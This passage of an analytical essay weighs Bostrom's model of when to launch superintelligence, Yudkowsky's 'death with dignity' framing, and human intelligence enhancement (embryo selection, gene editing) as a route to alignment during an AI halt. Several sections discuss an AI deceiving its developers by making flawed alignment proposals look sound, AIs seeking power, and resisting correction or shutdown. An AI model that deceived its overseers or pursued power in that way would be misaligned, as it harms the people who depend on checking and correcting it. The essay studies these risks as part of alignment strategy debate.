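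The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the harm of waiting. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Waiting is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and humanity faces other threats that superintelligence might help to remove. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

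He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If p is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. This limit is so high mainly because the assumed gain in lifespan is enormous. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

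Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Expected remaining life, if the launch comes after t years, is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk if the launch came now, and r is the rate at which research shrinks that risk. The first term counts the years people live before the launch, so the model includes the benefit described above. The second term multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow.

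The best delay makes this total as large as possible. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rounded to whole years. The discounted columns assume that people care 3 per cent less about each further year into the future.

| Yearly fall in risk from research | 50% initial risk | 50% risk, discounted | 99% initial risk | 99% risk, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
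| None | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | 58 years | 825 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | 36 years | 97 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 11 years | 16 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years |

Bostrom stresses that the best delay is usually modest. If research is fast, the risk soon falls far enough to justify launching, and if it is slow, waiting achieves little unless the initial risk is very high. However, the results depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. When the choice is between launching now and never launching, applying the 3 per cent discount cuts the highest acceptable risk from 97 to about 44 per cent, because the later centuries of a 1,400-year life then count for very little. Bostrom points out that assuming a better life after launch has the opposite effect. If life afterwards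 is twice as good, the discounted model again favours launching at once at 50 per cent risk, provided research reduces that risk by no more than 1 per cent a year.

Bostrom's model counts less against MIRI's position than his surgery comparison suggests. Kraus recounts that Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. At that level of risk, if research makes no progress, the best policy under Bostrom's formula is never to launch, even without discounting, whereas at 95 per cent it is to launch at once. Few people could defend a risk estimate precise enough to choose between those policies.

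Bostrom also assumes that risk falls smoothly as research continues, whereas a pessimist about research would expect little improvement until some other remedy arrives, and a large one afterwards. Suppose the risk stays at 95 per cent for 20 years, then drops to 20 per cent when the remedy works. By Bostrom's formula, launching now gives an average of 70 years of life and waiting gives nearly 700, although about two-fifths of the people now alive would die before the launch. The calculation assumes that the remedy is certain to work and that the pause lasts the full 20 years, so it shows only that a slow remedy can be worth waiting for even when ordinary research is not.

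Bostrom's more detailed model divides the wait into two phases. In the first, researchers do not yet have AGI and can study only its precursors. The second begins once AGI exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly for the first weeks or months of this phase, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to stay fast for perhaps another year and then slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who doubts the research method would not expect this rapid progress to solve the problem, because all the testing would still come before the first critical try.

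The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so on Bostrom's account they should generally prefer an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should move faster. Someone who thinks years beyond about 70 add little to a life would wait significantly longer, but Bostrom suspects this intuition comes from the poor health and loneliness that often accompany old age today.

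Fewer people would die during a pause if medicine improved without AGI. Bostrom gives the example of a world that is confident it can cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years without AGI. That world might wait 50 years for a much safer launch and lose fewer lives than 10 years of waiting would take today. This helps the case for a halt that leaves specialised medical AI alone, as Soares wants. More people would die during a halt that also held back medicine.

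Several of the other risks on Bostrom's list depend on how governments carry out a pause. Algorithms and chips might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. A pause with no end date might become permanent, and Bostrom thinks this danger is greatest under a tightly enforced global ban, because development could not continue anywhere. MIRI does not want a permanent halt either and would count one as a serious loss.

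Bostrom does not offer *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a complete guide to policy. In the online discussion of the paper, he appears to have written that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. He notes in the paper that he found in 2003 that even very long delays could be right for someone who also counts future generations, if the delays lower the risk of extinction.

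Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work improves humanity's prospects by more than that year's other dangers reduce them. Binder was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. That is far below the 97 per cent in Bostrom's simplest model, though Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks.

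### Choosing among long shots

Bourgon's reason for turning MIRI towards policy was that every other plan looked even less likely to succeed. This reasoning holds even if a halt is unlikely. If a campaign for a halt has a 2 per cent chance of saving humanity and the best research plan has a 0.5 per cent chance, the campaign is the better choice.

In the race model, with a 20-year lead time, speeding up X tenfold adds about 0.75 percentage points to the chance that X comes first, while slowing AI tenfold adds about 33. A campaign to slow AI tenfold that had about a 2 per cent chance of success would therefore be worth as much as a guaranteed tenfold acceleration of X, assuming that the two cost the same and that a failed campaign does no harm.

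Grace argues that people worried about AI used to be enthusiastic about huge efforts to solve very hard technical problems, but dismissed slowing AI because it would mean coordinating many people. She thinks it far from obvious that coordination is much harder than designing a safe machine that could take over the world before anyone builds an unsafe one. She also points out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. For example, countries have barely pursued human cloning, even though cloning might make them more competitive and they never explicitly coordinated to avoid it.

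Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post of April 2022 is about how to act when success looks this unlikely. He proposed measuring "dignity" by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent adds about one bit, as does raising it from 50 to 67 per cent.

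This reasoning assumes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. Effort changes the chance a lot in the middle of the curve and hardly at all near the bottom, which is where Yudkowsky thought humanity was. On the log-odds scale the curve becomes a straight line, so the same effort adds the same number of bits anywhere on it. Seven projects that each added one bit would together raise a 1 per cent chance of survival to 56 per cent, if their effects really multiplied. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, but he thought that humanity's ability to use an unexpected stroke of luck would depend on how much useful work people had already done.

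Yudkowsky also wanted to stop people from wishful thinking. Someone who faces near-certain defeat may decide to assume that some obstacle does not exist, because everyone is dead anyway if it does. He objects that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes four, each with a 20 per cent chance of being true, is planning for a world that has less than a 0.2 per cent chance of being real.

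In the same post, he imagined DeepMind and Anthropic both backing off from building dangerous AI, and guessed that Facebook's AI lab would then destroy the world perhaps a year later. He still counted this as a slight improvement. Since 2023 he has demanded a worldwide halt, so that no other company could take over.

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish was willing to assume that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He rejected Yudkowsky's framing because he found it demotivating and doubted it would help him improve those odds. His alternative comes from card games, where a losing player works out which cards could still win and plays as though one of them will come.

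Log odds alone cannot show that a halt is the best long shot. They rise whenever the probability of survival rises, so someone with a settled view of the situation would rank plans in the same order by either measure. The rankings can differ when people are unsure how bad things are. As one commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, someone who wants to maximise the plain probability of survival should favour plans that would work if things are better than they look, because effort makes the most difference in that case. A pessimist who admits they could be wrong about alignment research therefore has some reason to keep supporting it during a campaign for a halt.

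The comparison must also include the damage a failed campaign could do. Bostrom warns that if calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, later warnings will be less credible. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* had a similar worry about MIRI's message that alignment is hard. If the field then made progress, or merely seemed to, MIRI could lose too much credibility to switch to other arguments about AI risk. The reply on MIRI's behalf was that MIRI does not rely on that argument alone, but wants to keep making it because it believes the argument is true.

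## Why would smarter humans succeed where today's researchers fail?

Human intelligence enhancement means raising people's mental ability through methods such as embryo selection, gene editing or brain emulation. Anyone who expects today's best scientists to fail at alignment needs a reason to expect smarter ones to do better.

### Knowing when an idea will work

Yudkowsky and Soares think smarter humans might succeed more because of better judgement than because of greater inventiveness. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalising, or seeing only the evidence that suited them, and correct for it. They might even reach the point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed".

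This is an extreme form of calibration. A well-calibrated person is right about 90 per cent of the things they feel 90 per cent sure of. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept enhanced researchers who still made plenty of mistakes, as long as they were not systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields. But if there is only one critical try, a perfectly calibrated team that launches a superintelligence at 90 per cent confidence may be taking a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone. The team would need to be almost certain of success, and that certainty would have to be justified.

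An invented example shows how accurately researchers would have to judge proposals for aligning a superintelligence. Suppose that one in 100 plausible proposals would work, and that researchers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they approve 9 good ones and 99 bad ones, so an approved proposal has about an 8 per cent chance of working. To raise that to 95 per cent, they would have to approve only about one in 2,100 bad proposals. If they also had better ideas, so that one proposal in ten worked, they could approve about one in 190 bad proposals and still reach 95 per cent.

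Yudkowsky and Soares think no safe experiment could weed out the bad proposals, so researchers have to rely on their own judgement to do it. Well-calibrated researchers would be useful even if they were no more inventive, because if they knew that their favourite proposal had an 8 per cent chance of working, they would refuse to build it. Their refusal would prevent a disaster but leave alignment unsolved.

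Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as evidence that people can judge well from little data. He worked out general relativity by thinking hard about a few clues, decades before anyone could see satellite clocks drift from clocks on the ground. They add that this kind of genius is rare even among the best scientists.

Einstein shows that such a feat is possible, but he is a poor example of reliable judgement. He spent roughly his last thirty years looking unsuccessfully for a unified field theory, and he never accepted quantum mechanics as a complete account of nature. Yet anyone choosing a physicist to trust in 1930 would have had excellent reasons to choose him. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why they want people who surpass him, but then no historical figure can show that such people would be well calibrated.

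### Does higher ability bring better calibration?

Yudkowsky and Soares cite no psychological studies for this premise, and testing it would require a carefully designed study. Suppose everyone in an experiment claims to be 80 per cent sure of every answer. Participants who get 80 per cent right will look perfectly calibrated, and those who get 60 per cent right will look overconfident, although neither group can tell which of its answers are wrong. To separate calibration from ability, psychologists would have to give the more able participants harder questions, so that both groups got the same share right, and then compare their confidence.

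The questions would also have to be ones on which people want a particular answer, because intelligence could help someone notice their own bias but could also help them defend it. A brilliant researcher who has spent ten years on a theory can think of better replies to critics than a mediocre one, and may be harder to talk out of it. Enhanced alignment researchers would have their reputations at stake, and might also face pressure from a world impatient for the halt to end.

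Even if intelligence and calibration were strongly correlated among people alive today, the correlation might not hold for the enhanced humans Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, who would be smarter than anyone in history. Yudkowsky and Soares also blame human error on more than a lack of intelligence, calling humans as a class "insufficiently savvy, careful, and self-aware". Intelligence tests may not measure carefulness and self-awareness, so a programme that raised test scores might not improve them. The programme could partly make up for this by choosing the enhanced candidates with the best record of predictions on questions that others can check, but their skill at prediction would still have to carry over to alignment.

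### "Back off and augment"

Yudkowsky stated the plan most bluntly in an exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Kosoy (2023) assessed objections to Yudkowsky by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about experiments. She divided the field into "Prosers", who want to reproduce problems in the laboratory and improve their designs step by step, and "Poets", who put more weight on solving problems on paper before they appear in real systems. She called herself a Poet and Yudkowsky a typical one.

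Yudkowsky rejected the description in the comments. He wrote that he does not expect solutions on paper to work either, and that guessing the answer is "still impossibly hard" even with some safe attempts on weaker systems. He wants humanity to "back off and augment" rather than stop and look for a brilliant theory. Kosoy amended her text to call him a "sort-of Poet".

She then asked how augmented people would solve the problem, if not through clever theory or by guessing and testing safely on weak systems. He replied that they could solve it however they liked, once they were "past the point of expecting things to work that sometimes don't work". He said he had some guesses, but that any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder".

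Another participant thought this attitude was harmful to agent foundations, MIRI's older line of research, because newcomers are expected to work out the basics alone. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived quantum mechanics or general relativity but did useful work once others had supplied the foundations. The participant also suggested that Yudkowsky's hints might be of little use, or might be hard to separate from information that would help people build dangerous AI. A defender pointed out that Yudkowsky had already published more than a million words on how to think about such problems, but conceded that fewer researchers had taken up his approach than one would have predicted ten years earlier.

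If a few exceptional people can lay foundations on which others build, as in the physics example, humanity might need only a handful of enhanced researchers, with ordinary scientists doing much of the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares instead speak of "a large number of upgraded researchers". They could reply that laying foundations and judging a finished design both take exceptional ability, and that the judging matters more when a mistake would be disastrous.

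Yudkowsky can reasonably leave the solution undescribed, since someone who could describe it would have less need of enhanced successors. But he names no intermediate results that would show whether the plan was on track. His criterion is that the researchers no longer expect something to work when it sometimes fails, and unenhanced people would have to decide when a group had met it.

### Handing the problem to humans or to AI

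A commenter on Kosoy's review said that Yudkowsky had reinvented the AI companies' own plan, "except worse". OpenAI's superalignment programme, which has since collapsed, aimed to have AI do the research on aligning more capable AI. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Anthropic now seems to make the same idea a central part of its strategy. Their own plan does resemble this, since they introduce human enhancement as a "more realistic method of passing the whole problem off to some smarter entity".

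The commenter thought the human version was worse because people can control AI in ways nobody would accept for humans, and have stronger incentives to do so. Developers can run an AI thousands of times in invented situations, alter it and delete it. The commenter argued that if Yudkowsky can assume humans stay well-meaning as they become more intelligent, overseeing an AI should be even easier.

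Another participant replied that enhancement is a biology problem, because it starts with people who are presumed to be aligned and tries to make them more intelligent. The companies start with machines they presume to be intelligent and try to align them, which is the computer science problem at issue.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that solving alignment appears to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence than scientists have gained in seventy years, and they expect any AI able to provide that understanding to be smart enough to deceive its developers. If the developers rejected every plan in which they saw flaws, the plan they finally accepted might still have flaws too complicated for them to spot. In the invented example above, an AI that was good at making bad proposals look good would raise the share of bad proposals that reviewers approve.

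Christiano favours one proposal for making AI's work easier to check, which is to divide it into small steps that people verify separately. This gives an AI fewer opportunities to mislead any one of them. Kosoy doubts that enough of the research can be divided this way. Checking an informal argument may require learning a new way of thinking about the subject, and nobody can learn that from one small piece.

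The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He hopes AI could do a great deal of this work, and that it would help people evaluate the more philosophical parts, which he admits are harder because people mostly have to judge them by thinking alone.

If present-day people "simply can't tell" which solutions are right, they can't verify a solution from an enhanced team either. Governments would have to rely on trust in the team's honesty and calibration when deciding whether to end the halt. The advantage of enhancement over AI therefore depends on whether enhanced people would deserve more trust than AI would.

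### Would enhanced humans keep human values?

Yudkowsky and Soares think smarter humans would succeed. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes humans as "pre-aligned" in a way that AI is not, since the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Enhanced researchers would keep essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. They would only need to work out how to build a truly aligned superintelligence, without having to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger.

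A commenter on Kosoy's review quoted a critic who finds this position inconsistent. Yudkowsky distrusts complex systems that nobody can take apart and analyse, and a human brain is such a system. The critic argues that someone terrified of machines smarter than people could not be comfortable with humans of IQ 300 who still had drives for status and other animal instincts.

The reply in the thread was that good behaviour and good intentions are different things. Today's language models mostly produce good outputs, but on the pessimists' view, whatever produces them may have nothing to do with caring about people, so making it more powerful could have unpredictable results. Humans do care about each other at least somewhat, and should continue to unless someone radically alters their brains.

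Long experience with very intelligent humans, who have not turned out to have alien goals, answers part of the objection. But that experience supports modest enhancement much better than it supports raising IQ to 300, which would be more than 13 standard deviations above average on the usual scale. It is unclear how far beyond von Neumann a person could go and still count as modestly enhanced. Changing a brain a great deal without understanding it could alter its motives as well as its abilities.

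In an earlier essay from the same series, Carlsmith agrees that enhanced humans would inherit human motives by default, but adds in a footnote that these motives may not make them safe. AIs are usually expected to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and the same reasoning applies to human-like goals. He thinks people can live comfortably together largely because society limits what any individual can get away with. History does not show that humans routinely pass up chances to seize power when they would probably succeed. Humans are also not especially "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or shut them down.

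Yudkowsky and Soares's own story about Bob, the mock dictator, also supports this, since Bob is an ordinary human. A team that designed the first superintelligence could have far more power than Bob. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. They expect the problem to be manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, become smarter only slowly and work in an institution with well-designed incentives.

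Those safeguards are more plausible for biologically enhanced people than for brain emulations. An enhanced scientist has one body, needs sleep and lives among other people who can watch and outvote them. Carlsmith notes that emulations, like AI, could run very fast and exist in many copies, and would also have to retain their human motives over time. Emulations could therefore do much more research, but they would lack some of the limits that make individual humans safe enough to live with.

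Well-meaning enhanced people could still make matters worse by accident. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) asks whether human intelligence amplification would simply produce more smart people to build dangerous AI, a question several people had put to tsvibt, who works on amplification. tsvibt concludes that amplification would reduce the risk overall, but collects the reasons for thinking otherwise in a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*. An enforced halt would considerably weaken the worry that enhanced people would build dangerous AI, since they could not legally join the race. Without a halt, nothing would ensure that they chose to work on alignment rather than on more capable AI.

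### What would they have that safe AI researchers lack?

Carlsmith also says, in a footnote, that anyone who thinks even an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) would fail needs some story about why enhanced humans would do better. He defines an alignment MVP as AI that can safely do every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, so building one would provide fast and plentiful expert labour. If neither humans alone nor an alignment MVP could solve the problem, humanity could decide never to build superintelligence, or it could turn to enhanced humans. Carlsmith broadly supports enhancement if people pursue it ethically and cautiously.

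How much Carlsmith's challenge matters depends on what the pessimist expects to go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that developers will fail to build trustworthy AI researchers in the first place. Enhanced humans have a clear advantage here, because they already have human motives and nobody has to discover how to install them. The challenge does not weaken this argument.

The question does apply to a pessimist who grants that AI systems doing alignment research would be honest and as good as the best humans, but still expects them to fail. Enhanced people would then have no advantage in motives, so they would need some ability that the AI lacks. The obvious candidate is calibration. AI that matched the best human experts might share their overconfidence, and running more copies of it would then not help much. If ten reviewers each approve 10 per cent of bad proposals, the chance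 that all ten approve a given bad proposal is one in ten billion if their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent if they all make the same mistakes.

But this reply assumes that enhancement would improve humans' calibration and that AI's calibration would not improve in the same way. Developers can train and test an AI's confidence on huge numbers of questions with known answers, far more than any person could attempt. That skill might not carry over to alignment, where nobody can check the answers, but the same is true for enhanced humans. Honest AI researchers might also help design somewhat more capable successors, just as enhanced humans might help with the next generation. Pessimists of this kind don't yet have a good answer to Carlsmith's challenge.

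### Why the race would have to stop first

Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancing human intelligence might make alignment solvable, provided that many enhanced researchers have "a significant number of years or decades" to work on it. They write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. Even if AI-assisted medicine produced such people early, they do not expect them to win a race against companies building unaligned superintelligence.

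They also don't expect enhanced humans to keep up with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares the idea to trying to build a cyborg horse to compete with the Model T using 1908 technology. A horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but the car will come first, even if the horse's designers start twenty years early.

The race model adds the years that enhanced researchers spend on alignment to the lead time. With AI slowed tenfold and a 20-year lead time, enhancement had a 34 per cent chance of arriving first. If the researchers then need ten years to solve alignment, they have a 27 per cent chance of finishing before superintelligence arrives. Without a pause, the same ten years cut the chance from 0.2 to 0.02 per cent. The plan can therefore still work if alignment research is slow, provided the pause lasts, but it has almost no chance if AI development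 is unrestrained.

Yudkowsky and Soares call it "very uncertain" whether enhancement would work out. They invite people who dislike the idea to help shut down frontier AI development anyway, and to argue later about whether governments should ban or subsidise enhancement. That is a sensible way to build a coalition, but an ally who rejects enhancement and shares their doubt about human ability would need some other way for the halt to end safely.

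## Can human intelligence be raised far enough, and how long would it take?

Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that biotechnology researchers have told them of promising near-term approaches, but they don't quantify their goal. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), the enhancement advocate tsvibt sets a numerical goal of creating many people whose mental ability is seven standard deviations above average.

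One standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so seven standard deviations above average would be an IQ of 205. If ability follows a bell curve all the way up, about one person in a billion is at least six standard deviations above average, and about one in a trillion is at least seven above. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so probably none of them reached seven. No IQ test could confirm a score that high, because psychologists set the scale by comparing people with one another. The figure still gives a rough idea of how much the methods would have to achieve.

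### Choosing among embryos

Clinics already test embryos for serious single-gene diseases. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF) they take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and implant an embryo without the faulty gene. Intelligence is harder to select for because it depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people. The effects can then be added up into a polygenic score for each embryo, and parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

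In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their results, they simulated 10 million couples and found that choosing the best of ten embryos added 11.5 IQ points on average.

The expected gain is roughly

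E(n) × √(r²/2) × 15 IQ points

where n is the number of embryos and r² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score predicts. E(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, and is 1.54 for ten embryos. The formula halves r² because only half of the genetic variation in a population lies between siblings. The other half lies between families, and parents can choose only among their own embryos. With ten embryos and a score that predicts 10 per cent of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × 0.224 × 15, or about 5 points.

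Shulman and Bostrom's gain of 11.5 points would require a polygenic score that predicts half of the variation in intelligence, and no current score comes close. In the preprint *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, Lin and Plomin (2025) report that the older intelligence score predicts about 5 per cent. A score for years of schooling predicts up to 9 per cent of the variation in intelligence, because researchers could train it on three million people instead of about 270,000. Lin and Plomin combined the two scores and tested them on about 10,000 white British children. The combined score predicted almost none of the variation in infancy but 12 per cent by early adulthood.

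Estimates of how accurate the scores could become also differ. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique of the technology, uses a large study of siblings to put the ceiling at 14 per cent. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis from 2016–17, puts it above 33 per cent. The table shows the gain the formula would give at each level of accuracy.

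| Share of variation predicted | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (older intelligence score) | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 12% (combined score) | 5.7 points | 9.2 points |
| 14% (ceiling from siblings) | 6.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 33% (older ceiling) | 9.4 points | 15.3 points |
| 50% (implied by Shulman and Bostrom) | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Even these gains are too high if the score predicts differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, beyond the halving already in the formula. Parents give their children a home as well as genes, so if a variant is common in families that read to their children, a study of unrelated people will count some of the effect of reading as an effect of the variant. Siblings share a home, so this part of the score's predictive power disappears when parents compare their own embryos. *Developmental Correlates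 of Epigenetic and Polygenic Indices of Cognition and Educational Attainment*, published in April 2026, found that the education score's effect on cognition fell by roughly half between non-identical twins. The cognition score's effect fell by less. If the combined score also lost half its effect, the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos would fall from 5.7 points to 2.8, so a realistic figure today is three to six points.

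A gain of three to six points is smaller than the eight-point difference that *Science fictions* gives between one person's scores on tests taken a month apart. Ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number, and even 1,000 would only about double the gain. If every child gained 5 points, nearly four times as many people would have an IQ above 160, which could matter a great deal to science. But that would require almost universal IVF, and it would not reliably produce anyone more intelligent than von Neumann.

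### Selecting again and again

Shulman and Bostrom saw much more potential in iterated embryo selection. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They could repeat this until large changes had built up. Each round would take six months or less, so several generations of selection would fit into a few years, and only the last would have to be born. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that in theory this could raise heritable traits by several standard deviations.

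The main technical obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Scientists in Japan have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has reported a human birth by this route. Another version of *Iterated embryo selection* cites median forecasts by users of the prediction site Metaculus of 2033 and 2036 for the first such birth. A first birth would not show that several rounds in a row were safe. Avoiding inbreeding would also require many donors or extra screening, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them.

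In the *Overview*, tsvibt estimates that ten standard deviations of selection with such methods could add about 50 IQ points. This assumes a score that predicts 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. Such a score has a correlation of about 0.35 with IQ, so each standard deviation of selection on it adds about a third of a standard deviation of IQ, or about 5 points. tsvibt thinks a related method, selecting among cells as they divide to form eggs or sperm, could achieve the same gain in a few months for roughly $100,000, if someone develops the necessary cell biology.

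If half of the score's effect disappears within families, the 50 points become 25. Even 50 points is less than half of tsvibt's target of 105 points above average. To reach that target with the same amount of selection, the score would have to predict about half of the variation in IQ. Starting with exceptionally able donors would close part of the gap.

### Editing embryos

Editing changes DNA directly. According to *Embryo editing for intelligence* (2016), an abandoned draft of a cost-benefit analysis, one advantage of editing is that it could in principle improve a single embryo, whereas selection works only if parents have many to compare.

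Animal research shows that genetic changes can improve at least some kinds of learning. In 1999 a team led by Joe Tsien gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in memory, and the mice learned several tasks faster. That single gene had a large effect, but the plan for humans relies on hundreds or thousands of genes with tiny effects. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after editing only one gene in their embryos to try to protect them from HIV. A court in China later sent him to prison.

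Scientists would have to make many accurate edits in one cell and then grow a healthy child from it. tsvibt considers the second step the main bottleneck. Cells carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and an embryo develops properly only if these marks are in the right state. Nobody yet knows how to set them reliably in a cell that has spent a long time in a dish.

*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, by GeneSmith and kman (2023), two pseudonymous writers on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed forecast of the gain. With the data then available, they expected ideal edits to an embryo to add at most about 30 IQ points. Their model adds up the estimated effects of individual genetic variants, and would predict an IQ of about 900 for someone with the better version of every one. They don't believe that figure, because they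 expect simple addition to fail somewhere beyond the normal human range.

One reader of the proposal suggested that it might fail because many variants may act on the same few biological quantities, such as how quickly the brain prunes its connections. A little more of such a quantity might help most people, but someone who received every variant that increases it would go far past the best value. GeneSmith points out that breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, which shows that selection can take a trait far outside its natural range. But these chickens have serious health problems, which GeneSmith blames on breeders who put growth before health. Body weight is also a much simpler trait than good scientific judgement.

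### When the children would be ready

An enhanced child would need about 20 to 25 years to become a researcher. Ordinary embryo selection is available now, so the first researchers born through it could start work around 2046 to 2051, with a gain of a few IQ points. If the first birth from lab-grown eggs or sperm comes between 2033 and 2036, and repeated selection works immediately, the first researchers born that way would start between 2053 and 2061. GeneSmith, an advocate who has founded a gene-editing company, guessed in early 2025 that embryo editing could produce healthy children of extraordinary ability in five to eight years. Even that guess puts the first researchers in the 2050s.

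These dates make the race model's 20-year lead time look optimistic for any method with a large gain. With that lead time, a 20-year halt to AI gave enhancement a 9 per cent chance of arriving before superintelligence. If the lead time is 30 years and the other assumptions stay the same, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. A method that worked on adults and had a 10-year lead time would have a 26 per cent chance. If the halt lasts only as long as governments might conceivably maintain it, adult enhancement could therefore matter more than a larger gain in children.

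Another advantage of adult methods is that governments could offer them to people who already understand alignment and have shown good judgement, whereas nobody can know at conception what a child will want to do. Some exceptionally able children would become composers or go into finance, so a programme would need many more children than the number of researchers required.

### Editing the adult brain

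GeneSmith and kman want to edit genes in the brains of working alignment researchers. They would put the instructions for a gene editor into tiny bubbles of fat, like those used in some COVID-19 vaccines, and inject the bubbles into the bloodstream. The bubbles would carry a molecule that lets them cross from the blood into the brain. Brain cells would then build the editor, which would change their DNA.

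Newer gene-editing tools make this less far-fetched than it was in 2012. The original CRISPR editor cuts both strands of DNA, and the cell often repairs the cut badly. Base editors, which date from 2016, change one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Prime editors can rewrite short stretches.

GeneSmith and kman start with the 30 points they would expect from ideal edits to an embryo and reduce that figure for each practical problem. They assume that half of the edits succeed in an average brain cell, that an edit has half as much effect in an adult as in an embryo, that the tools can reach 90 per cent of the variants, that 98 per cent of variants are safe enough to target, and that unwanted changes remove 5 per cent of the benefit. Together, these reductions leave 21 per cent of the original gain, or about 6 points. They think 2,500 edits could add over 100 points with data on three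 million people instead of about 135,000.

The biggest uncertainty in this calculation is whether editing genes in an adult brain would change ability at all. Genetic studies compare people whose DNA has differed since conception, and many of the relevant genes may have their effect before birth or in childhood. GeneSmith and kman give the example of DCX, a gene active in young neurons, whose activity falls about eightyfold between the second trimester of pregnancy and age 27. In response to this concern, they argue that about 84 per cent of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain, that genes involved in connections between neurons stay active throughout life, and that gene therapy has cured adults of diseases such as sickle cell anaemia.

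Sickle cell anaemia is a weak comparison, because the body constantly makes new blood cells, which can carry the corrected gene, whereas an adult brain keeps most of its neurons and the wiring they formed in childhood. One reviewer of the proposal thought that perhaps 1 to 20 per cent of the effect would remain in adulthood, rather than half. That would reduce the 100 points from the larger database to between 2 and 40, and the 6 points from present data to 2.5 at most. tsvibt, who favours enhancement, optimistically puts the limit for adults at two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points.

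Several biologists who commented on the proposal considered delivery the hardest practical problem. The manager of a laboratory that modifies immune cells wrote that it is difficult to get genetic material into more than 70 per cent of cells even in a dish, with chemicals that doctors could not use in a living brain. The manager estimated that just proving the idea in mice would take 10 to 20 years and many millions of dollars. GeneSmith replied that companies treating brain diseases already have strong reasons to solve delivery. GeneSmith also cited a mouse experiment in which a virus carried an editor into the brain and about 60 per cent of neurons received the intended change. But that experiment involved a single edit, and the proposal needs hundreds or thousands.

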